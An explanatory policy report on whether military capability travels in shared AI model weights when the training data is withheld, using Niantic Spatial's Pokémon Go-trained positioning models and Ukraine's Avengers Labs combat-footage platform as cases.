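# Military capability in AI model weights when the training data is never shared

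## What changes hands when a model is shared but its training data is not?

Nearly all current artificial intelligence (AI) uses machine learning. Engineers give a program many examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit the examples. The finished program, called a model, runs without the examples. A drone can carry a model that recognises tanks while the photographs used to train it stay on a server in another country.

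A company or government can give others a trained model, or the use of one, while keeping the raw data (the original images, video or text). Niantic Spatial, a company spun out of the original developer of the game Pokémon Go, used players' scans of public places to help train navigation models and now has an agreement with Vantor, which supplies mapping software to the defence sector. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes how Ukraine lets companies and allied states train models on its combat footage but does not let them take the videos away. What a trained model contains determines how militarily useful it is to the recipient and how much control the data holder keeps by withholding the files.

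### From data to weights

A dataset is a collection of records that a computer can process, often with labels that people have added, such as a box around each vehicle in a video frame. A model uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that are set during training. In a neural network, they fix the strength of the connections between artificial neurons, as Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* explains. Training changes the weights a little at a time to make the model's outputs less wrong, as measured by what IBM's *What is model training?* calls a loss function.

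Suppose a delivery firm records the parcel's mass in kilograms, *x*, and the flight time in minutes, *y*, for 1,000 drone flights. Its model is a straight line, *a* + *bx*, with two weights, the intercept *a* and the slope *b*. Training starts from a bad guess, say *a* = 20 and *b* = 0, which predicts 20 minutes for any parcel. One record shows a 5 kg parcel and a 10-minute flight, so the prediction is 10 minutes too high and the loss, the square of the error, is 100. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, which is 20 for *a* (twice the error) and 100 for *b* (twice the error times *x*). Training multiplies each rate by a small step size and moves the weight by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.01, *a* drops to 19.8 and *b* to −1, and the prediction for that parcel drops to 14.8 minutes. After many passes through all 1,000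 records, the weights settle close to the best fit, say *a* = 30 and *b* = −4. Training a large language model uses the same kind of procedure to adjust billions of weights.

Now the firm gives another company the numbers 30 and −4 and nothing else. The recipient can predict that a 2.5 kg parcel allows 20 minutes of flight, even if none of the 1,000 drones carried that load. This use of finished weights on a new input is inference. What the recipient cannot do is list the flights. The slope and intercept supply two equations, the records contain 2,000 unknown numbers, and endlessly many different sets of flights would have given the same line. (Even here the protection has a limit: somebody who already holds 999 of the records, and the exact slope and intercept, can solve the two equations for the last one.)

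The recipient can also keep training the model, which is called fine-tuning. A recipient in a colder country might start from 30 and −4, train on 20 flights of its own and end up with 26 and −4. The slope of −4 still comes from 1,000 flights that the recipient has never seen.

If the firm had instead sent a lookup table listing every load and its recorded flight time, it would have sent the data itself. Some real models are close to lookup tables. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, points out that k-nearest neighbours models, which handle a new case by finding the most similar stored ones, contain raw training records by design. If those records are personal data, the regulator treats handing over the model as a transfer of personal data.

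Most models lie somewhere between the line and the table, depending partly on how many weights they have relative to the amount of training data. If the delivery firm's model had 1,000 weights instead of two, it could fit a curve through every recorded point, provided no two parcels weighed the same. Anyone who entered a load from the records would then get the exact recorded flight time back, but predictions for other loads might be far off. Engineers call this overfitting. The ICO links overfitting to privacy attacks on models, but adds that models that aren't overfitted can still be vulnerable.

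Researchers have roughly measured how much data a language model's weights can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits in another family of small models, so the figure depends on the set-up. Morris and colleagues also mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text filled about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per weight, that model could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. Text compresses well, but not nearly that well, so the weights could not hold a full copy even if the estimate, which comes from much smaller models, is quite inaccurate.

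By the same calculation, however, a one-gigabyte archive of field reports would fit into the 8-billion-weight model with room to spare. Training does not necessarily store every record that would fit, but Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full and only then start learning general patterns. The ratio for the internet-sized dataset should therefore not reassure a data holder who lets others fine-tune a large model on a small, sensitive collection.

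### Copies, facts and skills

Weights may carry copies of particular training records, facts about particular places or objects, and general skill. Morris and colleagues make a related distinction between what a model stores about its specific dataset and what it has learned about the process that produced the data. Their example is a training record that gives the value of 2 to the power 100. A model that returns the right digits may have stored that record or may be able to multiply, and the output alone is not enough to tell which.

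In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split parts of a 7-billion-weight language model into components and ranked these by how strongly the model's loss, averaged over many inputs, depends on each. Components that many inputs share rank above those that serve only a few records. The researchers deleted low-ranked components in three layers and measured what the model could still do.

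| Task after the deletion | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text word for word | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from the weights alone | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The deletion removed most of the model's recitation but left its reasoning intact, so memorised text and skills evidently sit in partly different places. Facts fall in between, because a fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" is specific but not tied to any one sentence the model saw. Accuracy held up well on common facts but fell by 78% relative to the unedited model on rare ones, such as who runs a given company. Arithmetic does not fit this pattern neatly, since most people would call it a skill, yet it suffered more than factual recall did. Merullo and colleagues leave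 open whether the model had memorised sums or relies on narrow mechanisms for exact calculation.

Their test on images is more relevant to cameras and drones. They trained an image classifier with random false labels on a tenth of its pictures. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorizing them. The deletion cut its recall of the false labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing memorized copies therefore need not make the shared model less capable.

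Navigation software can even put the two sides of this division in separate files. A visual positioning system works out where a camera is by matching what it sees to a stored or learned map. The simplest such map, according to *Accelerated Coordinate Encoding* (Brachmann, Cavallari and Prisacariu, 2023), is a database of pictures with their camera positions, which is another lookup table. The paper's own system, built at Niantic, has two parts. The larger, 11 megabytes of weights trained on 100 indoor scenes, converts a patch of any image into a numerical description. The smaller, 4 megabytes trained in about five minutes on pictures of a single place, converts those descriptions into coordinates in that place. On a standard set of indoor rooms, the two together located 97.1% of test frames to within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. A 4-megabyte file trained on a square in Kyiv would be useless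 in Warsaw, but the 11-megabyte file would work in both cities.

General skill can also fill gaps in what a model has been shown. *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence* (Brachmann and Prisacariu, 2024) gives the example of a church scanned only from the front. A model of that one place fails behind the building, but the proposed global model would infer the likely shape of the back from thousands of other churches.

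A data holder's assurance that it did not share its data therefore covers only the original files. Niantic Spatial told the games site Kotaku that sharing the scans "is not part of the agreement" with Vantor, and that its models are "not a copy of or a means of accessing" them. Both statements can be true even if the models retain much of what they learned from the scans about particular places and about places in general.

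### When a capability is military-relevant

Capability here means what a model can do on inputs it has not seen, measured by its performance on a task. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DODAF*, a framework for describing defence systems, similarly defines a capability as an ability to achieve an effect "under specified standards and conditions" by performing a set of tasks. A capability is military-relevant if it helps armed forces with such a task, whether or not the model's makers intended it to. The U.S. telecommunications agency NTIA likewise classifies "dual-use" models, those with both civilian and harmful uses, by what they could enable, such as powerful cyberattacks. A model still counts as dual-use even if its supplier has added safeguards against the harmful uses.

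A drone needs to navigate without GPS when an enemy jams the signal, and also when it flies between tall buildings. *SatFix* (2026) measures how well a model can recover a drone's position and heading from a satellite map of the area and either a single slanting view from the drone or a short clip. The benchmark has 83,160 frames from 1,540 locations, and the 839 test locations do not appear in the training set. A good score must therefore come from skill, since the map supplies the facts about each new place. Someone who received such a model would hardly need the training images as long as they had satellite maps.

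Vehicle recognition works the same way. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, the country's Avengers Labs system detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in a military video feed and takes 2.2 seconds per item. These figures describe a task and how well the system performs it, but a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it, because a system that flagged every object would score 100%. A dataset's contribution is then the difference in performance between a model trained with it and an otherwise identical model trained without it.

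### Four arrangements

The most open arrangement is to hand over the data. The recipient can then copy it, combine it with other data and train as many models as it likes, and the data holder has only the protections that a contract or statute provides. The pressing question is then whether data licences, copyright and privacy law apply to the models trained on the data as well as to the data itself.

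In a data room, outsiders train a model inside a controlled computing environment and leave with the weights, while the data stays in place. Ukraine's partners work this way, and health research has used similar rooms for years. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, describes "trusted research environments" whose staff check every file before it leaves. Weights are harder to check than a table of averages, and *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls the job "very much a specialist activity" with many unresolved issues. Data rooms also raise questions about how much of the training footage somebody could recover from the exported weights, how well the model works in other places and against other targets, and whether export controls cover weights that cross a border. The same questions arise when the data holder trains the model itself and delivers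 the finished version.

With a hosted model, the recipient gets neither the training data nor the weights, and instead sends inputs to the owner's server and receives outputs. The ICO notes that the owner can watch for suspicious queries, limit the number of queries or suspend an account, but loses most of this oversight once a customer runs the whole model locally. A customer of a hosted service can still collect the outputs and train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. This raises the question of whether skill can pass from one model to another without the weights being shared. Hosting also keeps the owner involved in each use, which bears on who is responsible for a strike that the model assisted.

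Finally, a developer can leave the data out of training. This gives the data holder the most control over the records, but the model may still gain the capability from other data or from later fine-tuning by someone else. Experiments are needed to test whether filtering the data keeps the capability out. Outsiders also need a way to check that the developer left the data out. Vantor denies using Pokémon Go data directly but will not confirm whether the scans went into training the model it plans to deploy, according to NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped U.S. develop military…* (2026). Checking this without the company's help would require a method for detecting a dataset's influence in the finished weights.

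## What did Pokémon Go scans contribute to a navigation model offered to the military?

Pokémon Go, released in 2016, is a phone game in which players walk around real streets to catch creatures overlaid on the camera's view. John Hanke, the founder of its developer, Niantic, had earlier run Keyhole, a mapping company that took money in 2003 from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital arm. DroneXL, a drone news site, cites a release from that year in which In-Q-Tel credited Keyhole with supporting U.S. troops in the Iraq War. Google bought Keyhole in 2004, and Hanke started Niantic inside Google in 2010.

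### From PokéStops to a defence partnership

According to PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems*, Niantic announced tasks in 2020 in which players film real places, and in 2021 it let players team up for these tasks at PokéStops, the landmarks where players collect items. A scan was a short video, often a full sweep around a statue or a building front. Scanning was optional, and players had to accept extra terms and upload the video, for which they received in-game items. Niantic said in 2024 that merely playing the game did not train any AI model. The company describes the scans as showing public points of interest, though one Dutch player told the newspaper Trouw that he had also scanned the inside of his flat.

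Unlike images from satellites and camera cars, the scans gave Niantic views from a pedestrian's height, including views of places that cars cannot reach. They also showed the same spot at different hours and in different seasons, with position data attached. Brachmann and Prisacariu wrote that by November 2024 Niantic had scans of 10 million locations and had switched on its positioning service at more than 1 million of them.

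That month Niantic announced its plan for a Large Geospatial Model, a single model of how places around the world look and fit together. Two days later Brian McClendon, then Niantic's head of engineering, took questions at an event held by the investigative group Bellingcat. A former British Army officer told him such models would be "unbelievably useful" to the military. According to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’*, McClendon replied that he "could definitely see" governments and militaries buying one, but said a use specifically about "adding amplitude to war" would be an issue.

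Niantic split in 2025. Scopely, a games company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund controls through Savvy Games Group, paid $3.5 billion for Niantic's games, including Pokémon Go. The deal closed in late May. The mapping technology went to a new company, Niantic Spatial, with McClendon as chief technology officer. Niantic's original investors own the new company, with some investment from Scopely, according to PetaPixel's *Pokémon GO Players Helped Build a 30 Billion AR Image Map* (2026).

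Niantic Spatial gained a defence partner, Vantor, at the end of that year. Vantor, a satellite imagery company called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025, is a prime contractor to the U.S. National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In the joint press release from Vantor (2025), dated 16 December, the two companies promised a positioning system for "GPS-denied" places, where an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signal or the signal does not reach. Vantor's Raptor software would locate aircraft by comparing their camera feeds with Vantor's 3D terrain data. Niantic Spatial's software would locate people and vehicles on the ground by comparing their feeds with its own model. Both would use the same coordinates, so a drone overhead could find a spot that a soldier had marked. The companies planned field tests for early 2026.

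Few people outside the industry noticed the partnership until June 2026, when Trouw connected it to Pokémon Go. The story spread quickly, and within a week both companies had given statements to several news outlets.

### How a picture becomes a position

Niantic's positioning system began as a large collection of small maps. Each map covers one place and is a neural network, like the 4-megabyte file in the Accelerated Coordinate Encoding system described above. The network learns from frames of a scan, using a camera position and direction for each frame that are either already known or calculated by the software. Given a patch of a frame, such as the corner of a statue's plinth, the network predicts the corner's 3D coordinates. The software then calculates where a point at those coordinates would appear in the frame. The loss is the distance in pixels between that point and the real corner.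 The same corner appears in many frames shot from different spots, and only its true position makes the loss small in all of them.

To locate a new camera, the software calculates the camera's position from the network's estimates of where points in the scene are. Suppose the network places the two edges of a doorway 2 metres apart, and a camera facing the doorway, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, shows them 100 pixels apart. The camera must then be 1,000 × 2 ÷ 100 = 20 metres away. More points determine how far to the left or right it is and how it tilts. Some of the network's estimates will be wrong, because a van has parked in front of the plinth or a tree has lost its leaves. The software therefore calculates a camera position from each of many small groups of points and keeps the position that agrees with the most points.

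The finished map's weights encode the layout of the place well enough to return coordinates for a corner or a window ledge, but the map contains no photographs. The section on recovering data covers how much of the original scene someone could rebuild from such weights.

In November 2024 Brachmann and Prisacariu put the collection at more than 50 million networks with over 150 trillion weights in total. That total is a sum over separate maps, so it isn't comparable to the number of weights in a single chatbot model. Each network has about 3 million weights on average, and a phone in front of a fountain needs only the networks for that fountain. Several networks can cover the same place, so the number of networks is not the number of places mapped.

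A collection like this fails where the scans run out, as with the church scanned only from the front, because the networks don't share what they learn about how churches look. The Large Geospatial Model was meant to fix this by pooling what the local networks had learned. Brachmann and Prisacariu write that it "extrapolates locally by interpolating globally", meaning that it would infer the unscanned back of this church from what the networks had learned about the backs of many others.

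In 2024 the Large Geospatial Model was still a plan, and the evidence for it was modest. Niantic's MicKey network could work out the relative position and orientation of two cameras even when they faced each other from opposite sides of a scene. Niantic had trained it on a tiny fraction of its raw data, which it had shared with academics but not with a defence company. By the end of 2025 the press release with Vantor described the Large Geospatial Model as a working product. In the Fortune article *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots*, Gioino (2026) reported that the model had been trained on billions of images with known camera positions, and that Coco Robotics was putting the technology into its fleet of about 1,000 delivery robots.

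McClendon told Fortune that the player scans are "very high-quality ground training data" that helps the company make use of poorer datasets. The company trains on "very concentrated places" and then applies the result to more widely available images of lower quality, which he called "bad" data.

This remark matters more for the military question than the size of the archive does. A model that has been trained on images of a fountain in Utrecht from a hundred angles, in sun and rain, with the right answer supplied each time, may have learned which features of a scene stay the same when the light and the viewpoint change. If that skill carries over to other scenes, the model can apply it to an army's own blurred drone video of a village in Donbas that no player ever visited, where a map of the fountain would be no help.

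Niantic Spatial sells its system in roughly this form. In its answers to customers' questions, the company says that not every area needs its own scan, that customers can add their own mapped data, and that devices on the ground can find their position on a map made from drone footage. In April 2026 it released a version with what it calls "global visual coverage", which a million scanned landmarks could not provide by themselves.

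### Thirty billion of what, and who has them?

News reports disagree about the size of the archive. Trouw, and the outlets that followed it, reported nearly 30 billion scans, while Gioino and PetaPixel reported 30 billion images. The figure almost certainly counts images. By Niantic's own figures, it was receiving about 1 million scans a week in late 2024, and at that rate 30 billion scans would have taken more than 500 years to collect. Each scan contains hundreds of images, and at 200 per scan, 30 billion images would come from 150 million scans, or about three years' worth. Gioino also gives the number of scans in the training data as "hundreds of millions".

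Sources disagree about whether Niantic Spatial still holds the scans. In June 2026 a company spokesperson said that "Pokémon GO data is not shared with Niantic Spatial" now that the game belongs to Scopely, and that scanning and data sharing ended as part of the handover. Some journalists took this to cover all the data. Parreno (2026), in *Niantic Spatial Explains Why They Did Not And Cannot Sell Pokemon Go*, concluded that the company has no rights to the data at all, and PC Gamer wrote that it no longer has access to scanning data. But Kotaku, which received the same statement, wrote that Niantic Spatial "owns all the original scans", and DroneXL agrees.

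The spokesperson described a flow of data that has stopped, but did not mention handing over or deleting what Niantic had collected before the sale. In March 2026, ten months after the split, the company told Fortune that its system compares a robot's pictures with public data and with "proprietary datasets we've collected". Niantic Spatial therefore probably kept the old scans, but it has not explicitly said so. Keeping them would let the company train new models on them at any time, rather than rely only on what earlier models have already learned.

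### What the two companies say

The statements came out piecemeal, to different journalists, and they are easier to judge next to each other.

| Question | Niantic Spatial | Vantor |
|---|---|---|
| Did player scans train the models? | Yes. They were "one component", it told Kotaku; it had earlier told Trouw that they trained an "early version" | Would not tell Trouw whether they trained the model it plans to deploy |
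| Does Vantor receive the scans? | No. Sharing them "is not part of the agreement" | No. It told PC Gamer that it has no access to them |
| What does the positioning rest on? | Models that are "not a copy of or a means of accessing" the scans | "Our own 3D data that we produce from our satellite imagery" |
| How far along is the work? | "Very early stages" | It is "exploring adapting" the ground system |

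On the second question the companies agree, and nothing in the reporting contradicts them. Vantor did not get the raw data.

Vantor's answer to the third question is accurate only for Raptor, the airborne half of the system. Raptor uses Vantor's satellite-derived terrain data, to which Pokémon Go players did not contribute. The purpose of the partnership is to add a ground half, which Niantic Spatial supplies.

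The first question caused most of the confusion. Kotaku reported that Vantor had denied any use of Pokémon Go data in creating the model. The Guardian's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* (Taylor, 2026) reported that both companies confirmed the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models (general models that a company adapts to many uses) but denied that Vantor had received the scans. The two reports are consistent if the denial Kotaku reported covered only Vantor's own direct use of the scans. But Trouw had asked about the particular model that Vantor means to put into drones and robots, and a statement about Niantic's models in general does not answer that question.

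### How far the scans can be followed

Nobody disputes that Niantic used the scans in its first positioning system. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company built it from scans players chose to take in games, but that "no single source defines the model" and that much of the newer data comes from business customers.

The scans very probably influenced the models that Niantic Spatial was selling in mid-2026, although the phrase "early version" suggests that they dropped out later. That could have happened if engineers had thrown away the old weights and started again on other data, but they had good reasons not to. They could continue training from the old weights, as the delivery firm's customer did with its slope of −4. They could also use the old model's answers as training examples for a new one, or include the scans again if the company kept them. In each case the scans would influence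 the new model. The June statement to Kotaku supports this conclusion, saying that scans helped train the company's foundation models and that "these models are being used across a range of sectors".

The step from those models to Vantor's product is less certain. In the joint release, McClendon said the Large Geospatial Model lets the combined system work in a shared frame of reference, which implies that Vantor would get to use that model or something derived from it. Six months later, however, Vantor was only "exploring" an adaptation. Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026) observed that nothing directly links Vantor's work to data from players. That was fair if a direct link means a document tracing the scans into a fielded weapon, but it understates the companies' own statements, which cover every step except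 the last.

It is also unclear from the press release whether Vantor would hold the weights or only send queries to Niantic Spatial's servers. A system for use under jamming can hardly depend on a constant connection to a server. Niantic Spatial's *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* advertises to defence customers that the company's products need little connectivity and run at the "tactical DDIL edge", military shorthand for field devices whose communications are denied, disrupted, intermittent or limited. Such products need the weights, or at least a compact version of them, on the device. If Vantor's version works the same way, Niantic Spatial would lose much of the oversight that the owner of a hosted model has.

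There is very little evidence of how much the scans helped. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethics professor at Delft University of Technology and an outside observer, told Trouw that development "would never have progressed so quickly" without them, but also that the players' contribution was perhaps minimal. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the scans, and the companies' public statements in June included no such comparison.

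The published performance figures describe how well some version of the system works, but they do not isolate the scans' contribution. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* cites a Niantic Spatial blog post reporting that the error fell by up to 70%, to about 1.5 metres, in early tests, but does not mention what the 70% is measured against. In its answers to customers, the company gives a better result from what it calls ground-to-air testing, in which the system located people or vehicles on the ground to within half a metre and half a degree. An error of half a degree moves the line of sight by about 4.4 metres at a distance of 500 metres, which would matter to anyone using the system to pass a drone the coordinates of a distant object. Neither figure shows that the two companies carried out the joint field tests they had planned for early 2026.

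Two statements suggest that the player scans contributed substantially. In 2024 Niantic's researchers called its data "a kind of data not many organizations have access to", and McClendon's remark to Fortune presents the player scans as the teacher for everything else. The researchers and McClendon both had an interest in making the archive sound valuable, since it set the company apart from competitors. But by 2026 the company had other sources, including its Scaniverse scanning app, its customers' recordings and drone imagery from a partner called Spexi. With enough of these it might have reached the same accuracy without the player scans, but later or at greater cost. A head start of a year or two would still be useful in a war where both sides are jamming GPS now.

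Niantic Spatial has continued to seek military buyers. A list of the company's posts includes a May 2026 announcement that its positioning system had been rated "Awardable" on the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a catalogue from which U.S. defence officials can buy technology without holding a new competition. Vantor has a separate U.S. Army contract, worth up to $217 million, for 3D terrain used in training and rehearsal, but The Decoder found no public evidence that player scans will be part of it.

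On 8 December 2026 Niantic Spatial released a new foundation model, Vega, and filed the announcement under defence as well as industry and robotics. According to *Introducing Vega*, the model can map hundreds of square metres in a few seconds, whereas the 2023 system took about five minutes to learn a single place. It can also match pictures taken at night or years apart against the same map. Vega builds its maps from the customer's own images, so any contribution from Pokémon Go scans would lie mostly in its general ability to match one view of a place to another. The company says only that it trained this ability on "real-world data".

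## How does Ukraine let allies train on combat footage that it keeps, and what does it still control?

Outsiders have had to piece together whether a military product contains anything learned from the Pokémon Go scans. Ukraine's defence ministry, by contrast, openly invites companies and allied armed forces to build better weapons software from Ukrainian combat footage, which stays on Ukrainian systems. The aim is to pass on capability, but it is harder to tell how much control Ukraine keeps once its partners have that capability.

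Ukraine's Ministry of Defence presents the arrangement as a trade. In its March 2026 announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, then defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said that partners would train on data from a modern war and Ukraine would get autonomous systems for the front sooner. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), allies and foreign companies had been asking for the data because models need it to learn how people and machines look and behave on a battlefield.

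### Two platforms

The Brave1 Dataroom came first. Brave1 is a government programme that helps Ukrainian defence companies develop and test their products. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the platform runs on software from Palantir, an American data analysis company. Its first focus was finding and intercepting enemy drones, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Service members recorded its images in the field, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* adds that they cover different weather, times of day and kinds of sensor.

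Avengers Labs, the platform that Ukraine has opened to foreigners, belongs to a centre inside the Ministry of Defence. The centre's team also built DELTA, the software Ukrainian units use to follow the battle and share drone video. Most of the platform's data comes from DELTA, and the dataset grows as new footage arrives, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

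| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Brave1, with the defence ministry and other state bodies | The ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies |
| Data | Camera and thermal images of aerial targets | 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones |
| Users | Ukrainian companies only, more than 100 by June 2026 | Ukrainian companies, and partners from Britain and Denmark |

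Five million frames would be about 56 hours of video at 25 frames per second, whereas Steckler and Winter-Levy write of millions of hours of combat footage. The ministry said in March that its labelled frames came from tens of thousands of flights, or roughly 50 to 500 frames per flight. Partners therefore train on a small selection from the archive, and much of the selection's value lies in its variety of scenes and its labels. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian volunteer group that develops military technology, told the think tank CEPA that a company building a Shahed interceptor needs thousands of Shaheds seen from different angles, not pictures of trenches. The labels let the company find the relevant frames.

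The published results come mostly from the ministry's own detector, which it trained on the Avengers dataset and runs inside DELTA. This detector has the 70% detection rate mentioned earlier and processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. In March, by CEPA's account, the ministry said it was helping units target more than 2,000 Russian assets a day. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate with these figures and no score for a similar detector trained on other data, so we can't tell from them how much the combat footage contributed. There are no comparable figures yet for models trained by foreign partners. In June the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine mentioned a Brave1 participant whose technology can automate 95% of an interception, but did not say whether the company had trained it in the Dataroom.

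### Britain and Denmark join

Ukraine created the legal basis for foreign access in March 2026, but the first foreign companies did not join Avengers Labs until the autumn. In April, Ukraine promised German partners data from DELTA and other military systems (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). When Ukraine and Britain signed an AI partnership on 24 August, both governments called Britain the first international partner on Avengers Labs because, although Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before, it had never let a foreign country into the system where the training takes place (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*).

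The UK-Ukraine partnership is based on the UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, a one-page text that is not legally binding. Both sides promise to respect each other's "sovereignty" over data and to protect intellectual property. In return for the footage, Britain offers Ukraine help from British universities, researchers and technology companies, according to the UK government's announcement *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are already running pilot projects.

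One of the pilots combines British technology with Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into an alarm system for military bases. The UK government lists "protestors" among the people the system should guard against, and suggests airports, prisons and railways as later sites. It does not specify which Ukrainian data the project uses. The cables pick up vibrations in the soil, so drone pictures would be of little help, and the data may not come from the 5 million frames. Still, the pilot shows how quickly a partner can find uses for combat data that have no connection with the front.

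On 25 September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose projects for Avengers Labs. The ministry is especially interested in technology that keeps working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails, Livingstone writes. In August a defence source had told the military publisher Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

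Denmark followed on 17 November, when its armed forces signed their own access agreement and the Danish and Ukrainian defence ministers signed a broader declaration. Nordic Defence Sector's *Denmark gains access to Ukraine’s Avengers Labs AI platform* (2026) reports that Danish forces will train models on the same 5 million frames. The two countries' forces intend to develop models that both can use, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026), and Danish companies and researchers may take part. The Danish ministry has not announced what tasks the models will perform or when they will be ready.

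### From application to trained model

Ukraine's cabinet set the rules for Avengers Labs in Resolution No. 310, adopted on 12 March 2026. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, summarises them. A company sends the defence ministry details of its business and management, and the ministry has 30 days to review the application. Applicants must have no owners or managers with ties to Russia, own no business there, be free of sanctions and stay out of the occupied territories. They must also fit one of several categories, such as existing suppliers to the Ukrainian military. The ministry has published little about the rules for the Dataroom, except that developers must pass a security check.

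Foreign defence ministries and armed forces instead gain access through a treaty or an access agreement. The resolution excludes Russia, countries under certain EU arms restrictions, countries with seriously deficient money-laundering controls, and those on Ukraine's list of offshore zones. British companies also go through a selection at home, since the British ministry is collecting their proposals.

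Once admitted, a company works inside what the Ukrainian ministry calls a secure perimeter. The company brings its own model or trains a new one, and the platform supplies the labelled images. Nobody may extract, copy or pass on the images themselves. According to CEPA, each company gets data chosen for its project, while the full database stays with the government. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases it with a delay, according to Livingstone. The delay protects soldiers even if the data leaks, because a picture of a firing position is less useful to the enemy after the crew has moved.

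Under the resolution, developers can use the platform for testing and quality assessment as well as training. The ministry has not said whether it withholds some frames from training so that every company's models can be tested on the same images. Brave1 has a separate programme for field trials, Test in Ukraine, in which foreign developers try drones and software in conditions close to combat and get feedback from soldiers.

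### May the weights leave, and who owns them?

Much less is public about what happens after training. The strongest evidence that weights can leave Ukraine is in the resolution. It counts AI models developed in the project as "military-purpose goods", which the defence ministry may export with a permit from Ukraine's export control service. It is unclear from Asters' summary whether a foreign company may export its own model under the same provision or the ministry has to do it.

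The partners' plans also suggest that model weights will leave Ukraine. Danish forces could hardly use a jointly developed model in a drone without having its weights, and British products that must work when communications fail would need them too. Ukraine's other platform, the Dataroom, may later serve as a channel for sharing "battlefield-tested algorithms" with allies, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. Very probably, then, Ukraine will share some weights, with its officials deciding case by case.

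Ownership is murkier. The ministry writes that companies train "their own" models, which suggests that a company keeps what it brought in and improved, but a phrase in a press release settles nothing in law. Under the resolution, every access agreement must specify

- where and for how long the company may use what the ministry provides, and whether it pays
- that the permission is not exclusive
- how the ministry will monitor compliance, and who is liable for a breach
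- the rules on confidentiality, disputes and subcontractors.

Asters mentions no rule on who owns a trained model, or whether its developer may use it for another purpose or sell it to a third country. If the limits on place and time cover the trained model, a British company might need Ukraine's consent to sell a target detector to a Gulf state, for example. If they cover only the use of the platform, the company could train for a year, let the agreement lapse and sell the detector wherever British law allows.

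The individual licences probably determine what Ukraine still controls. In April 2026 Ukraine adopted a policy on intellectual property in the defence sector, under which contracts should establish who owns the results of a project and who may license them. The ministry has signed licences with the first companies on Avengers Labs but has not published them. Under the British declaration, the two governments would share the partnership's "outputs" with other allies "by mutual agreement", which is close to a resale rule. But the declaration binds neither government, and a company's own product may not count as an output.

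Elias Mercer points out in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* that the public announcements about the Dataroom do not cover who owns the datasets or whether Palantir may keep or use them outside the platform. Palantir wrote in 2020 that it does not and cannot reuse its clients' data for its own purposes, but that is a general policy, and the terms of the Dataroom contract remain private.

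### Does keeping the videos preserve leverage?

Steckler and Winter-Levy think that Ukraine, unlike most countries with one valuable thing to sell, has found a way to keep its bargaining power by making it hard for partners to leave. Data that a country hands over once gives it no further leverage, but partners who have to train on Ukrainian systems must keep dealing with Ukraine. A single centre controls the terms and can change or withdraw them. The war also keeps producing new footage, so partners who leave fall behind.

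The argument combines two kinds of control that are better considered separately. Suppose that a partner trains a target detector in 2026 and loses access in 2027, either because it fell out with Ukraine or the agreement expired. Whether Ukraine gave it copies of the footage affects what it can still do, but less than one might expect.

| What the partner can do after losing access | If it has copies of the footage | If it trained on the platform |
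|---|---|---|
| Run the finished detector | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Fine-tune the detector on its own footage | Yes | Yes, if it has the weights |
| Train a new kind of model on the old footage | Yes | No |
| Pass the old footage to someone else | Yes, whatever the contract says | No |
| Train on footage from after the break | No | No |

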